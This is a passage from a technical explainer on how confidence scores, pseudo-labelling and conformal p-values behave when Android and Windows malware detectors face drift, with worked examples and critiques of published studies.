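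At this budget, DeepDrebin's ordinary softmax confidence had the smallest excess area of the sixteen measures that Herzog and colleagues compared. Overall error in the benchmark was about 8%, so a useless ranking would have an excess area of about 7.7 in the table's units. DeepDrebin's confidence does clearly better than that, but CADE's distance does about as badly as a useless ranking. DRMD, the classifier with the highest F1, did not have the best ranking at any budget.

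Even a fairly good ranking left many errors among the accepted predictions. The 200 least certain apps contained 19% of DeepDrebin's errors, so 81% were elsewhere. With 400 labels a month, between 3.4% and 7.0% of the most confident tenth of predictions were wrong, depending on the measure. (This range leaves out three measures, two of them from CADE.)

The last column shows the F1 on the remaining apps after rejecting the least certain ones, with a threshold set each month to reject about 200. DeepDrebin's F1 fell from 35.4% to 31.1%, although its ranking was the best. This can happen because F1 ignores benign apps that the detector labels correctly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector catches 30 of them and raises 15 false alarms. It makes 85 errors, and its F1 is

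$$\frac{2\times 30}{2\times 30+15+70}=0.41$$

Now the detector rejects 50 apps. Of these, 25 are malicious, of which it had caught 15 and missed 10, and 25 are benign, of which it had labelled 15 correctly and flagged 10 by mistake. The rejected apps have an error rate of 40%, so the ranking has worked, and the error rate among the accepted apps falls from 8.5% to 6.8%. But F1 falls to 0.32, because half of the malicious apps the detector had caught are among those rejected. Whether the rejection was worthwhile depends on what an analyst's review costs and what happens to the rejected apps.

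CADE's distance shows the opposite pattern, with a poor ranking but a higher F1 after rejection. CADE relies on errors lying unusually far from the class centres, but on Hypercube Herzog and colleagues found them concentrated at ordinary distances. Pearce and colleagues found the same feature overlap in image networks.

### How the ranking changes over time

The first version of the study, from 2025, tested four classifiers on three older Android collections. It left out Barbero and colleagues' conformal method, Transcendent, which the current version includes. With 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's risk curve stayed near zero over most acceptance rates on two of the collections. CADE's softmax confidence did far worse. About 40% of its most confident predictions were wrong on the Transcendent collection, 12% on APIGraph and 6% on AndroZoo.

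The current version also reports each measure's failure AUROC, the probability that a wrong prediction has lower confidence than a right one. The table gives this for the first and last six months of evaluation, with 50 labels a month. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data | DeepDrebin's softmax | Drebin's SVM | CADE's softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 0.73 → 0.62 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
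| AndroZoo | 0.76 → 0.46 | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.55 → 0.50 |
| APIGraph | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.38 → 0.43 |
| Transcendent | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.52 |

DeepDrebin has a failure AUROC of 0.85 on APIGraph, while CADE has 0.38. Both use a softmax, so the difference must come from the logits. CADE's wrong predictions on APIGraph usually had higher confidence than its right ones, so rejecting its low-confidence predictions would mostly discard correct ones.

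Detection performance can improve while confidence becomes less reliable. On AndroZoo, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by about 1.8 points a month, but its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46. An operator who looked only at F1 would have thought the detector was recovering. With 400 labels a month, the failure AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.75.

Part of the problem may be that a few new labels have little influence next to a full year of old ones. In the first version of the study, training DeepDrebin on only 4,800 apps from AndroZoo's initial year, plus the new labels, reduced the area under its risk curve by 63% to 76%. Some of that reduction came from fewer errors rather than a better ranking, since F1 also rose from 57% to 75% with 100 labels a month. On the other two collections, keeping less old data changed the area little.

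### Labelling new training data

Monthly labels from analysts are expensive, so some systems retrain on their own predictions instead, a method called pseudo-labelling. The system treats every prediction above a confidence threshold, say 0.9, as correct and adds it to the training data. This only works if confident predictions are usually right on the new data.

DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, updated several linear models in this way, with no human labels after the initial training. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) reports that when other researchers tested DroidEvolver with a realistic ratio of benign to malicious apps, its performance dropped suddenly and severely. Those researchers attributed the drop to self-poisoning. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it relied on pseudo-labels alone.

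Such errors can reinforce themselves when a detector is retrained on its own confident labels. In the example of the app whose new server has zero weight in Drebin's SVM, the sigmoid gives "benign" a probability of 0.982, so the app passes the threshold and enters the training data as benign. If a whole campaign of such apps does the same, the detector sees the new server only in apps labelled benign, and retraining gives it a negative weight, which makes the server count as evidence that an app is harmless. If the weight is −1, another malicious app from the campaign that would have scored 0.5 and been caught now scores −0.5 and gets through, and it may later become a "benign" training example too.

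Whether the confidence threshold helps depends on how far the malware has already drifted. For the earlier detector, whose malicious scores drift from a mean of 4 towards the benign side, the table compares errors on all malicious apps with errors on those that pass a threshold of 0.9.

| Mean score of malicious apps | Labelled benign, all malicious apps | Labelled benign, those above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
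| 4 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 16% | 8% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −2 | 84% | 92% |

The threshold removes errors while most malware is still on the correct side of the boundary. Once most of it is on the wrong side, the wrong predictions are the more confident ones, so the threshold makes the labels worse.

This suggests that pseudo-labelling may work if drift is gradual and the detector updates often enough. Alam and colleagues make the same assumption and illustrate it with a two-dimensional data set that slowly rotates. The original classifier eventually mislabels most of the points, while one that retrains on its own labels at each step stays accurate. A new malware family that appears all at once on the benign side of the decision boundary would break the assumption.

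ADAPT updates a detector each month on the original human labels and new pseudo-labels. It uses a different confidence threshold for each class because Alam and colleagues found that malicious apps drift more and get lower confidence on average. In the drift example, with malicious scores centred on 2, a threshold of 0.9 admits 93% of benign apps but only 73% of malicious ones. A single threshold would therefore leave too little malware in the new training data.

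ADAPT also tries to make confidence itself more trustworthy, using a method called mixup. It blends pairs of training examples and their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $\lambda=0.7$ and the pair is a malicious app and a benign one, the target probability of malice is 0.7. The log-loss on this blend is lowest at log-odds of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, so larger scores no longer reduce it. For an ordinary example with a target of 1, they always do.

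Alam and colleagues report that ADAPT consistently outperformed competing methods on five data sets of Android, Windows and PDF malware. The gain comes from the whole procedure, which includes both mixup and slightly altered copies of the training examples. Mixup can lower a detector's confidence in its wrong predictions, but it blends the labels it is given, so a malicious app that the detector missed still contributes a benign label to every blend.

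Herzog and colleagues ask analysts to label the apps the detector is least certain about. This avoids false labels, but confident errors never reach the analysts, so the detector gets no direct correction for them.

### Watching average confidence for drift

Falling confidence seems like a natural sign that the data have changed, and it takes almost no effort to monitor. The table continues the drift example for a stream in which 10% of apps are malicious. The benign apps and the sigmoid stay the same throughout.

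| Mean score of malicious apps | Malware caught | Accuracy | Average confidence | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.977 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 96.4% | 0.971 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 0.967 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 15.9% | 89.5% | 0.971 | 0.77 |
| −4 | 2.3% | 88.2% | 0.977 | 0.58 |

Average confidence never falls by more than about 0.01, while the share of malware caught falls from 98% to 2%. An operator who sees several thousand apps a month could detect a dip of 0.01, but could not tell from its size that half the malware was getting through. Average confidence later returns to its starting value, so an operator who ignored the dip would no longer see it.

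Counting predictions below a fixed threshold has a similar weakness. Herzog and colleagues used data from the first half of 2022 to set each detector's threshold to send 400 apps a month to analysts, and left it unchanged. Over the next 30 months, DeepDrebin sent an average of 104 a month. The number of arriving apps also fell, from about 5,600 a month to 1,700, but this explains only about 100 of the monthly shortfall of 296. DeepDrebin was sending a smaller share of apps for review while its F1 was declining.

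On the same stream, a measure based on HCC's training loss sent 1,159 apps a month, and a random forest sent 415. F1 declined for all of these detectors, so the count mostly reflected how each detector's scores moved. The monthly updates may have contributed, since they change the scores even when the apps stay the same.

The confidence of Biswas's detectors is even less informative about the attacks they miss. Across the attack collections, the share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%, but average confidence on those attacks stayed between 0.99 and 1. This is partly because of how Biswas set the thresholds. An attack counts as missed only if its attack probability is below the threshold $t$, so confidence on missed attacks is always above $1-t$. If harmless prompts score so low that $t$ is 0.01, confidence on missed attacks must be above 0.99. Still, the confidence of a detector's "safe"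 verdicts would have given an operator no hint that nearly every attack was getting through.

In Alam and colleagues' study, malicious apps got lower confidence than benign ones, but when 10% of apps are malicious, a 0.10 drop in their average confidence lowers the overall average by only 0.01.

### When the ranking outlasts the calibration

In the middle row of the drift table, average confidence implies an error rate of 3.3%, but the actual rate is 7.0%. Confidence still ranks most errors below correct predictions, with a failure AUROC of 0.88, because the drifting malware has to cross the low-confidence band near the boundary while most benign apps remain far from it. The ranking also fails once the malware has crossed that band.

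Confidence can still fail to track error after engineers improve calibration. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares a classifier's accuracy at each acceptance rate with the accuracy a perfect ranking would give. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling substantially reduced ECE but did not close the gap in accuracy. Averaging several networks narrowed the gap because it can change the order of the predictions. The gap grew as the shift became more severe, including in a test on tissue images from another hospital system.

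Herzog and colleagues did not measure ECE, so their results can't show whether calibration or ranking failed first in their detectors. They show that ranking can survive years of drift when new labels arrive every month. In the last six months, the failure AUROC was above 0.6 in seven of the eight results for DeepDrebin and the SVM, with a high of 0.86, but had fallen below 0.5 in the eighth. An operator may therefore still be able to use confidence to decide which predictions an analyst should check first, even when the error rate at 0.98 confidence is no longer 2%. Checking whether the ranking still holds requires fresh labels, including some for confident predictions.

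## How conformal p-values measure fit to each class

A conformal p-value measures how ordinary a new object would be as a member of one class, by comparing it with known examples of that class. Each class is assessed separately, so both of an app's p-values can be low, whereas a sigmoid scores one class relative to the other.

### Building a p-value

To find an app's p-value for "malicious", an engineer first chooses a nonconformity measure, a number that is higher the less an app resembles malicious ones. With an SVM this can be the negated score, because typical malicious apps have high scores. The engineer then takes $n$ malicious apps that the SVM did not train on, the calibration examples, and computes their nonconformity $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$. If the new app has nonconformity $\alpha_{\text{new}}$, its p-value is

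$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

The count includes the calibration examples that are at least as strange as the new app. The engineer adds one to both the count and the total because the new app belongs to the group being compared. An app stranger than every calibration example gets $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible value. To get the p-value for "benign", the engineer repeats the procedure with benign calibration examples and uses the score itself as the nonconformity measure.

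The calibration examples have to be held out for the same reason as in Platt scaling. An ordinary new app would look strange compared with the SVM's own training examples, so its p-values would be too low.

*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) describes an older form of the method that uses all the data for both training and calibration. It provisionally gives the new object a label, adds it to the known examples, and recomputes the nonconformity of every example in the enlarged set. This can require a lot of computation. Jordaney's system trained a new classifier for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their Android data. Using a single split into training and calibration examples took 11.5 hours.

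### What exchangeability guarantees

Suppose the new app really is malicious and is exchangeable with the malicious calibration examples, meaning that reordering all $n+1$ apps would not change their joint probability. Each of them is then equally likely to be the strangest, the second strangest and so on. The new app gets a p-value of $k/(n+1)$ or less only if it is among the $k$ strangest, and the chance of that is at most $k/(n+1)$. For any threshold $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1,

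$$P(p\le\varepsilon)\le\varepsilon$$

The p-value for an object's true class is therefore at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. Unlike the fit of Platt's sigmoid, this guarantee does not depend on how the scores are distributed. But it is an average over calibration sets as well as new objects, so the rate for a particular calibration set can exceed 5%.

Engineers can also pool the calibration examples of all classes, but the guarantee then applies only to the classes together. In a collection like Drebin's, where 4.3% of apps are malicious, the 5% limit could hold even if every malicious app had a p-value below 0.05 for its true class, as long as very few benign apps did. Calibrating each class separately prevents this and, as *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) points out, lets the user control the equivalents of false positive and false negative rates.

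Calibrating each class separately leaves a smaller calibration set for the rare class. Among 1,000 calibration apps drawn in Drebin's proportions, about 43 would be malicious, so no p-value for "malicious" could be lower than 1/44, or 0.023.

### An example with nine apps per class

Suppose the calibration set has nine malicious apps with scores of 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.5, and nine benign apps with the negatives of those scores. The probabilities come from the example sigmoid with $A=-2$ and $B=0$, which was fitted on a larger set.

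| Score of new app | Probability of malice | p-value for "malicious" | p-value for "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.1 | 0.985 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3.1 | 0.998 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

All nine malicious calibration apps score above 1, and all nine benign ones score below 1. An app that scores exactly 1 therefore fits each class worse than any of that class's calibration apps, so both its p-values are $(0+1)/(9+1)=0.1$. The sigmoid still gives "malicious" a probability of 0.88 because the score is on the malicious side of the boundary. Five malicious calibration apps score 3.1 or lower, so an app that scores 3.1 has a p-value of $(5+1)/(9+1)=0.6$ for "malicious".

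With nine examples in a class, the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, so an operator who rejects apps with p-values of 0.05 or less would never reject any. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 examples per class, and reaching 0.01 takes 99.

Barbero and colleagues' formula leaves out the added one. Without it, an app with a score of 1 would get p-values of exactly zero. On average, one in ten genuine malicious apps would also get a p-value of zero for the malicious class, although a valid p-value for the true class should never be zero.

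### Choosing a nonconformity measure

In the table's last row, a score of 20 gets the highest possible p-value for "malicious" even though it is far from every calibration example. This happens because, under the negated score, a malicious app counts as strange only if its score is too low. To also catch scores that are too high, an engineer can use the distance from the class's average score instead. If the averages in the training data are 3.1 and −3.1, a score of 20 gets a p-value of 0.1 for both classes, and a score of 3.1 gets 1.0 for "malicious".

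Barbero and colleagues' example for SVMs uses the negated distance from the boundary, regardless of which side the app is on. This works for the predicted class but would be misleading for the other class, because an app with a score of 3.1 would get a p-value of 0.6 for "benign" as well.

The p-values depend only on the order of the nonconformity values, so any transformation that preserves this order leaves them unchanged. For example, the negated Platt probability of malice gives the same p-values as the negated score, however steep the sigmoid. Among apps labelled malicious, these p-values therefore never reverse the order by confidence, though apps with different confidence can get the same p-value.

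With a random forest, the measure can be the share of trees that vote against the class. For nearest-neighbour methods, *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) divides the distance to the nearest example with the same label by the distance to the nearest example with a different one. The guarantee would hold even if the measure were a random number, but Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the choice of measure mostly determines whether the results are useful. For example, no p-value based on the score of Drebin's SVM can separate the malicious app whose new server has zero weight from its harmless counterpart.

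### Credibility and conformal confidence

Jordaney's method reduces the p-values to two numbers. Credibility is the p-value of the predicted class, and conformal confidence is one minus the highest p-value among the other classes. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, the predicted class has a p-value of 0.32 and the other class has 0.08, so credibility is 0.32 and conformal confidence is 0.92.

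*A tutorial on conformal prediction* computes the same p-values for an iris with a sepal 6.8 cm long. The task is to classify the flower as *versicolor* or *setosa*, given the sepal lengths of 24 others of known species. The flower is *versicolor*, and its sepal is the longest of the 25. For each p-value, the tutorial counts flowers of both species together, and it tries three nonconformity measures.

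| Nonconformity measure | p-value for *versicolor* | p-value for *setosa* | Credibility | Conformal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of nearest-neighbour distances | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Distance from species average | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Being on the wrong side of a boundary, as in an SVM | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

All three measures favour the right species, but credibility ranges from 0.08 to 1. The flower's sepal is unusually long even for *versicolor*, so its distance from the average is large. It is also on the correct side of the boundary, and it is not strange at all by the third measure. Low credibility therefore means that an object is unusual in the respect the chosen measure captures.

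Jordaney interprets the four combinations of high and low values roughly as follows. The p-values are made-up examples.

| Credibility | Conformal confidence | p-value of predicted class | Highest other p-value | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.60 | 0.02 | The object fits the predicted class and no other |
| High | Low | 0.60 | 0.45 | The object fits at least two classes |
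| Low | High | 0.02 | 0.01 | The object fits none of the classes |
| Low | Low | 0.02 | 0.45 | The object fits another class better than the predicted one |

The last combination arises only when the classifier predicts a class that doesn't have the highest p-value. This can't happen in standard conformal prediction, which always predicts the class with the highest p-value. If that p-value is low, the others are too, so conformal confidence must be high. Jordaney evaluates the label from a separate classifier, and that label may not have the highest p-value.

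In an example from Gammerman and Vovk, a system that reads handwritten digits mistook a 6 for a 4, with a conformal confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. The high confidence means only that the other nine digits fitted the image badly, and the low credibility means that 4 fitted badly too. Gammerman and Vovk advise trusting a prediction only if conformal confidence is close to 100% and credibility is not below about 5%.

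### Prediction sets

Instead of evaluating a single label, conformal prediction can return every label that fits well enough. For a chosen error level $\varepsilon$, the prediction set is

$$\Gamma^\varepsilon=\{y:p_y>\varepsilon\}$$

where $p_y$ is the object's p-value for label $y$. The set leaves out the true label only when that label's p-value is $\varepsilon$ or less, so it contains the true label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. (Barbero and colleagues write "no more than", which reverses the guarantee.)

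With p-values of 0.32 and 0.08, the set contains both labels at an error level of 0.05, only the better-fitting one at 0.10, and neither at 0.35. An empty set must be wrong if the object belongs to a known class, and Gammerman and Vovk treat it as a warning that the object is unusual. In the example with nine apps per class, a score of 1 produces an empty set at an error level of 0.10, while a score of 3.1 produces a set with only "malicious".

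The guarantee applies to all prediction sets together, including those that contain every label and so can't be wrong. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* repeated the iris test on 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers, with an error level of 8%.

| Nonconformity measure | Both species | Right species only | Wrong species only | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of nearest-neighbour distances | 795 | 164 | 32 | 9 |
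| Distance from species average | 477 | 441 | 33 | 49 |
| Wrong side of a boundary | 762 | 195 | 42 | 1 |

The sets excluded the true species in 4.1%, 8.2% and 4.3% of cases, which is consistent with the guarantee, allowing for chance variation. But among the sets containing a single species, the error rates were 16%, 7% and 18%, so an operator who acts only on single-label predictions can't assume that 92% of them are right.

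### Testing for outliers

A p-value can also compare an object with a reference collection that has no class labels. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) study this test in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. The hypothesis is that the new object comes from the same distribution as the reference examples, and the p-value has the same formula as before. An operator who flags every object with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of ordinary objects, again on average over calibration sets.

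That average may be little comfort to an operator who has just one calibration set. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result, by Vladimir Vovk, for how much the false alarm rate varies from one set to another. If the nonconformity values have no ties, the rate follows a beta distribution:

$$\text{false alarm rate}\sim\text{Beta}(\ell,\;n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor(n+1)\varepsilon\rfloor$$

With 99 calibration examples and a threshold of 0.05, the false-alarm rate averages 5%, but about one calibration set in ten gives a rate above 8%. With 999 examples, one in ten gives a rate above 5.9%. An operator using such a set gets too many false alarms for as long as the set is in use. The same variation affects p-values computed separately for each class, especially for rare classes.

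Bates and colleagues raise the p-values slightly to protect against an unlucky calibration set. Knowing the true distribution of nonconformity would give each calibration example an exact p-value. Sorted from lowest to highest, these exact p-values would behave like $n$ sorted uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. They find upper limits $b_1\le\dots\le b_n$ such that, with probability $1-\delta$, every sorted number is at or below its limit. They then replace a p-value of $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. The probability that the calibration set gives too many false alarms at one or more thresholds is then at most $\delta$.

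With 1,000 calibration examples and $\delta=0.1$, one version of this correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and the lowest possible value, 0.001, to 0.0046. An object therefore has to be more unusual before the operator flags it, so the test misses more real outliers. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) reports simulations in which such corrections reduced both the risk of excess false alarms and the ability to find outliers.

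Combining many p-values creates a further problem because they all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that if a large batch has three times as many objects as the calibration set, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects individual outliers while limiting the expected share of ordinary objects among those selected. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit still holds, on average over calibration sets.

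### Two common misreadings

A p-value measures how well a score fits a class, not the probability that the label is right. In the example with nine apps per class, a score of 3.1 gives "malicious" a p-value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.998. These numbers are compatible because the p-values of genuine malicious apps are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, so 0.6 is ordinary and does not imply a 40% chance of error. Unlike the p-value, the probability also depends on how common malware is and how often benign apps get such a score.

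Correct predictions should therefore have an average credibility of about 0.5, which is what Jordaney found for Drebin on its original data. An operator who read this as a probability would think the detector was guessing. The p-values for the ten digits in Gammerman and Vovk's example sum to only 0.07. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) notes that turning conformal results into a single probability distribution requires an extra step that allows more than one answer.

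A p-value is computed to test the hypothesis that an object belongs to the class, as Jordaney correctly states. It is not the probability that the object has, or has not, drifted. A low p-value is evidence against the hypothesis, while a high one shows only that the test found no such evidence. If the nonconformity measure were a random number, about 95% of objects would have p-values above 0.05, whether or not they belonged to the class. Barbero and colleagues instead take the hypothesis to be that the object does not belong to the class, and treat a high p-value as disproving it. A high p-value does not prove that an object belongs, but their rule of rejecting predictions with low p-values still makes sense.

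They also interpret low credibility as a high probability that the object is drifting, but that probability depends on how common drift is. Even without drift, up to 5% of objects have a p-value of 0.05 or less for their true class. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 apps have drifted, and that 60% of those and 5% of the others have credibility of 0.05 or less. An operator who flags every app in that range flags 60 drifted apps and 495 ordinary ones, so only 11% of the flagged apps have drifted. If 2,000 of the 10,000 had drifted, the operator would flag 1,200 drifted apps and 400 ordinary ones, and 75% of the flagged apps would have drifted.

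## Whether p-values detect drift better than probabilities

In two malware studies, rejecting predictions with low p-values removed errors far better than rejecting those with low probabilities. But both numbers came from the same classifier, and with two classes, apps with the same predicted label usually rank in the same order by either number. So most of the reported advantage probably comes from how the researchers set the thresholds. P-values can detect more drift than probabilities if the nonconformity measure uses information that the classifier's score leaves out.

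### The first comparison

Jordaney also compared p-values with probabilities in the test of Drebin on the Marvin collection, where the detector caught only 36% of the malicious apps. Transcend, the rejection system, sets a separate threshold for each predicted label. One simple rule sets the threshold at the first quartile of the p-values for correct predictions on old data, so a quarter of those predictions fall below it.

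Using thresholds on p-values, Jordaney rejected 2,386 of the 4,500 malicious apps and 241 of the 4,500 benign ones. Before any were rejected, the detector had missed 2,890 malicious apps. If those included all the rejected malicious apps, missed malware fell from 32% of all predictions to 8% of the accepted ones, and the detector caught 76% of the malicious apps that remained.

Jordaney reports that p-values did better than probabilities across the whole range of thresholds. But the same threshold isn't equally strict for both. For the detector whose scores average −4 for benign apps and 4 for malicious ones, requiring a credibility of at least 0.9 rejects about 90% of ordinary apps, while requiring a confidence of at least 0.9 rejects 7%. If Jordaney compared the two measures at the same thresholds, the acceptance rates were very different.

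In the test with Windows malware families, the p-values of files from Tracur, the family left out of training, were all close to zero, while some of their probabilities exceeded 0.5. But files from known families had high probabilities, so a stricter confidence threshold might have rejected many Tracur files too. Suppose that all calibration files from family A have a probability of at least 0.9 for that family. A Tracur file with a probability of 0.55 for family A then gets the lowest possible p-value for it, and a confidence threshold of 0.9 also rejects the file. The advantage of the p-value is that it adjusts automatically to what is normal for each family.

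Barbero and colleagues criticize the Android test for merging two collections, Drebin and Marvin. They compared the features of old and new malware using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 697 between Drebin and Marvin, but averaged 190 between the training and test periods of a collection from a single source. They conclude that merging the data made drifting apps easier to detect. This may have inflated Transcend's results, but it doesn't explain why p-values did better than probabilities, since both were tested on the same shift.

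### A test over four years

Barbero and colleagues then developed Transcendent, a faster version of Transcend. They tested it on 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from AndroZoo, an archive of Android apps. They trained Drebin's SVM on apps from 2014 and applied it without updates to apps from the next 48 months. They used random search to choose a credibility threshold for each predicted label, maximizing F1 on the accepted predictions from 2014 while rejecting less than 15% of all predictions from that year.

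Transcendent can compute p-values in three ways. The inductive version holds out one part of the training data for calibration. The approximate transductive version holds out each of ten parts in turn, pools the resulting p-values, and trains one final classifier on all the data. The cross-conformal version keeps ten classifiers, each with its own calibration set, and accepts a prediction if most of them accept it. The table gives F1 averaged over the 48 months.

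| Predictions | Approximate transductive | Inductive | Cross-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in the credibility test | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.483 |
| Accepted by credibility | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Rejected by credibility | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| All, in the probability test | 0.456 | 0.405 | 0.455 |
| Accepted by probability | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.532 |
| Rejected by probability | 0.410 | 0.426 | 0.410 |

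Rejection by credibility raised F1 by 0.32 to 0.47, while rejection by probability raised it by about 0.08 in two versions and slightly lowered it in the inductive one. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the statistical support from p-values is significant and justifies the extra computation.

They also tested the inductive version on Windows programs and PDF files. P-values again did better on the Windows programs, where using probabilities meant rejecting many correct predictions. The PDF files, collected over five weeks, had drifted little, and probabilities worked much better on them than on the Android apps. P-values still did better, raising F1 on the accepted files to 1.0, and almost all the predictions they rejected were wrong.

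### Why p-values and probabilities rank apps alike

Among apps that an SVM labels malicious, Platt's probability and credibility based on the negated score both rise with the score. They therefore rank these apps the same way, except that apps whose scores lie between the same two calibration scores have equal credibility.

Every credibility threshold therefore has a matching confidence threshold that accepts the same apps. The table lists some of these pairs for "malicious" labels. It uses the example with nine calibration apps per class, in which the malicious apps' scores range from 2.0 to 4.5. The probabilities come from the example sigmoid with $A=-2$ and $B=0$.

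| Minimum credibility | Minimum score | Matching minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.982 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.988 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.998 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.9999 |

The matching holds whether or not the probabilities are calibrated. A sigmoid with a different slope would change the numbers in the last column but not which apps are accepted.

Drift doesn't always lower credibility. In this example, both p-values are at their minimum of 0.1 only for scores between −2 and 2, the gap between the two classes. A malicious app disguised well enough to score −5 gets a credibility of 1 and a confidence of 0.99995 for its "benign" label.

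The larger example shows how this affects an operator. As before, the scores of malicious apps drift from an average of 4 towards the benign side, with a standard deviation of 2. The operator computes credibility from a large calibration set collected before the drift, and rejects predictions with credibility of 0.05 or less.

| Mean score of malicious apps | Missed by the detector | Share of missed apps rejected |
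|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 59% |
| 2 | 16% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 28% |
| −2 | 84% | 12% |
| −4 | 98% | 3% |

The p-values identify most of the missed malware only while little is missed. A confidence threshold of 0.805 would reject exactly the same apps as the p-values at every step.

The argument is simplest for a single classifier with two classes. The cross-conformal version combines ten classifiers by majority vote. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) notes that this vote is equivalent to comparing the median of their credibilities with a threshold, and the paper uses the median to choose which apps analysts should label. The median can order apps differently from any one classifier's score. But the inductive version has only one classifier, and its p-values still did far better than probabilities.

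### How thresholds could create the gap

The test on Windows programs is the clearest evidence that the ranking does not explain why p-values did better than probabilities. Barbero and colleagues calculated nonconformity from the output probability of an ensemble of decision trees, so the p-values were computed from the same probabilities they outperformed. With one classifier and one calibration set, thresholds set directly on the probability could have given the same result.

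The PDF test is similar. The classifier was a random forest, and the nonconformity measure was the share of its trees that disagreed with the prediction. A forest's probability for its prediction is usually the share of trees that agreed, or something close to it. Barbero and colleagues report that probabilities led to too few rejections compared with p-values, but this difference reflects where the thresholds lay.

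The ranking argument implies that much of the gap in the Android results comes from thresholds, acceptance rates or differences between the trained classifiers. This is an inference, because Barbero and colleagues did not compare p-values and probabilities at equal acceptance rates on the new apps.

The classifiers differed somewhat, with F1 before any rejection 0.024 to 0.035 lower in the probability test. One possible reason is that Platt's sigmoid crosses 0.5 at a score of $-B/A$ rather than at zero, so labels based on the probability can differ from those based on the sign of the score. But the difference in F1 before rejection is less than a tenth of the gap in F1 on accepted predictions, which was between 0.30 and 0.42.

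#### Which predictions get rejected

A more likely cause is which of the two labels each method rejected. F1 among rejected predictions is zero whenever they include no correctly detected malware, even if they include thousands of harmless apps correctly labelled benign. The zero F1 therefore doesn't show that every rejected prediction would have been wrong, as Barbero and colleagues conclude.

The method seems to have rejected many correct labels. It rejected an average of about 26 apps a day, or roughly 19% if apps arrived evenly over the five years. Only about 10% of the collection was malicious, so at least 45% of the rejected apps were probably harmless. Unless the classifier had labelled all of these harmless apps malicious, the method rejected some correct "benign" labels.

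Rejecting only "benign" labels is a good way to raise F1. Among 1,000 apps, for example, the earlier detector catches 30 of the 100 malicious ones and raises 15 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.41. One operator rejects the 150 "benign" labels with the lowest confidence. Another uses the same ranking but rejects 125 "benign" labels and 25 "malicious" ones.

| | Only "benign" labels rejected | Both labels rejected |
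|---|---|---|
| Missed malicious apps rejected | 50 | 45 |
| Correct "benign" labels rejected | 100 | 80 |
| Caught malicious apps rejected | 0 | 15 |
| False alarms rejected | 0 | 10 |
| F1 of accepted predictions | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| F1 of rejected predictions | 0 | 0.35 |

Rejecting both labels removes 55 errors instead of 50, but it looks worse on both F1 measures. These results resemble those for probabilities in the Android test, where the rejected predictions had an F1 of at least 0.41 and so must have included malware that the detector had caught.

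If so, the SVM's ordinary score was much more useful under drift than the probability results suggest. Average F1 on accepted apps could reach 0.76 in the inductive version only if much of the missed malware had low credibility for its "benign" label. Malware with low credibility scored close to the boundary, so a suitable confidence threshold for "benign" labels would also have rejected it.

#### How the search sets the thresholds

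Barbero and colleagues' search draws candidate thresholds at random between 0 and 1. This suits p-values, because the p-values of correct predictions are spread roughly evenly over that range, whereas probabilities are often close to 1. In the example with nine apps per class, the table's thresholds for "malicious" labels run from 0.2 to 1 for credibility but only from 0.982 to 0.9999 for confidence. A random draw has an 80% chance of landing in the credibility range and a 1.8% chance for confidence.

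Barbero and colleagues don't describe a separate search for the probability thresholds. If they used the same one, it would often have tried confidence thresholds that rejected nothing. The search stops after 3,000 draws without an improvement, and in this example about 54 of those draws would fall in the useful range. So the scale alone would cause serious trouble only if the probabilities were much closer together than in this example.

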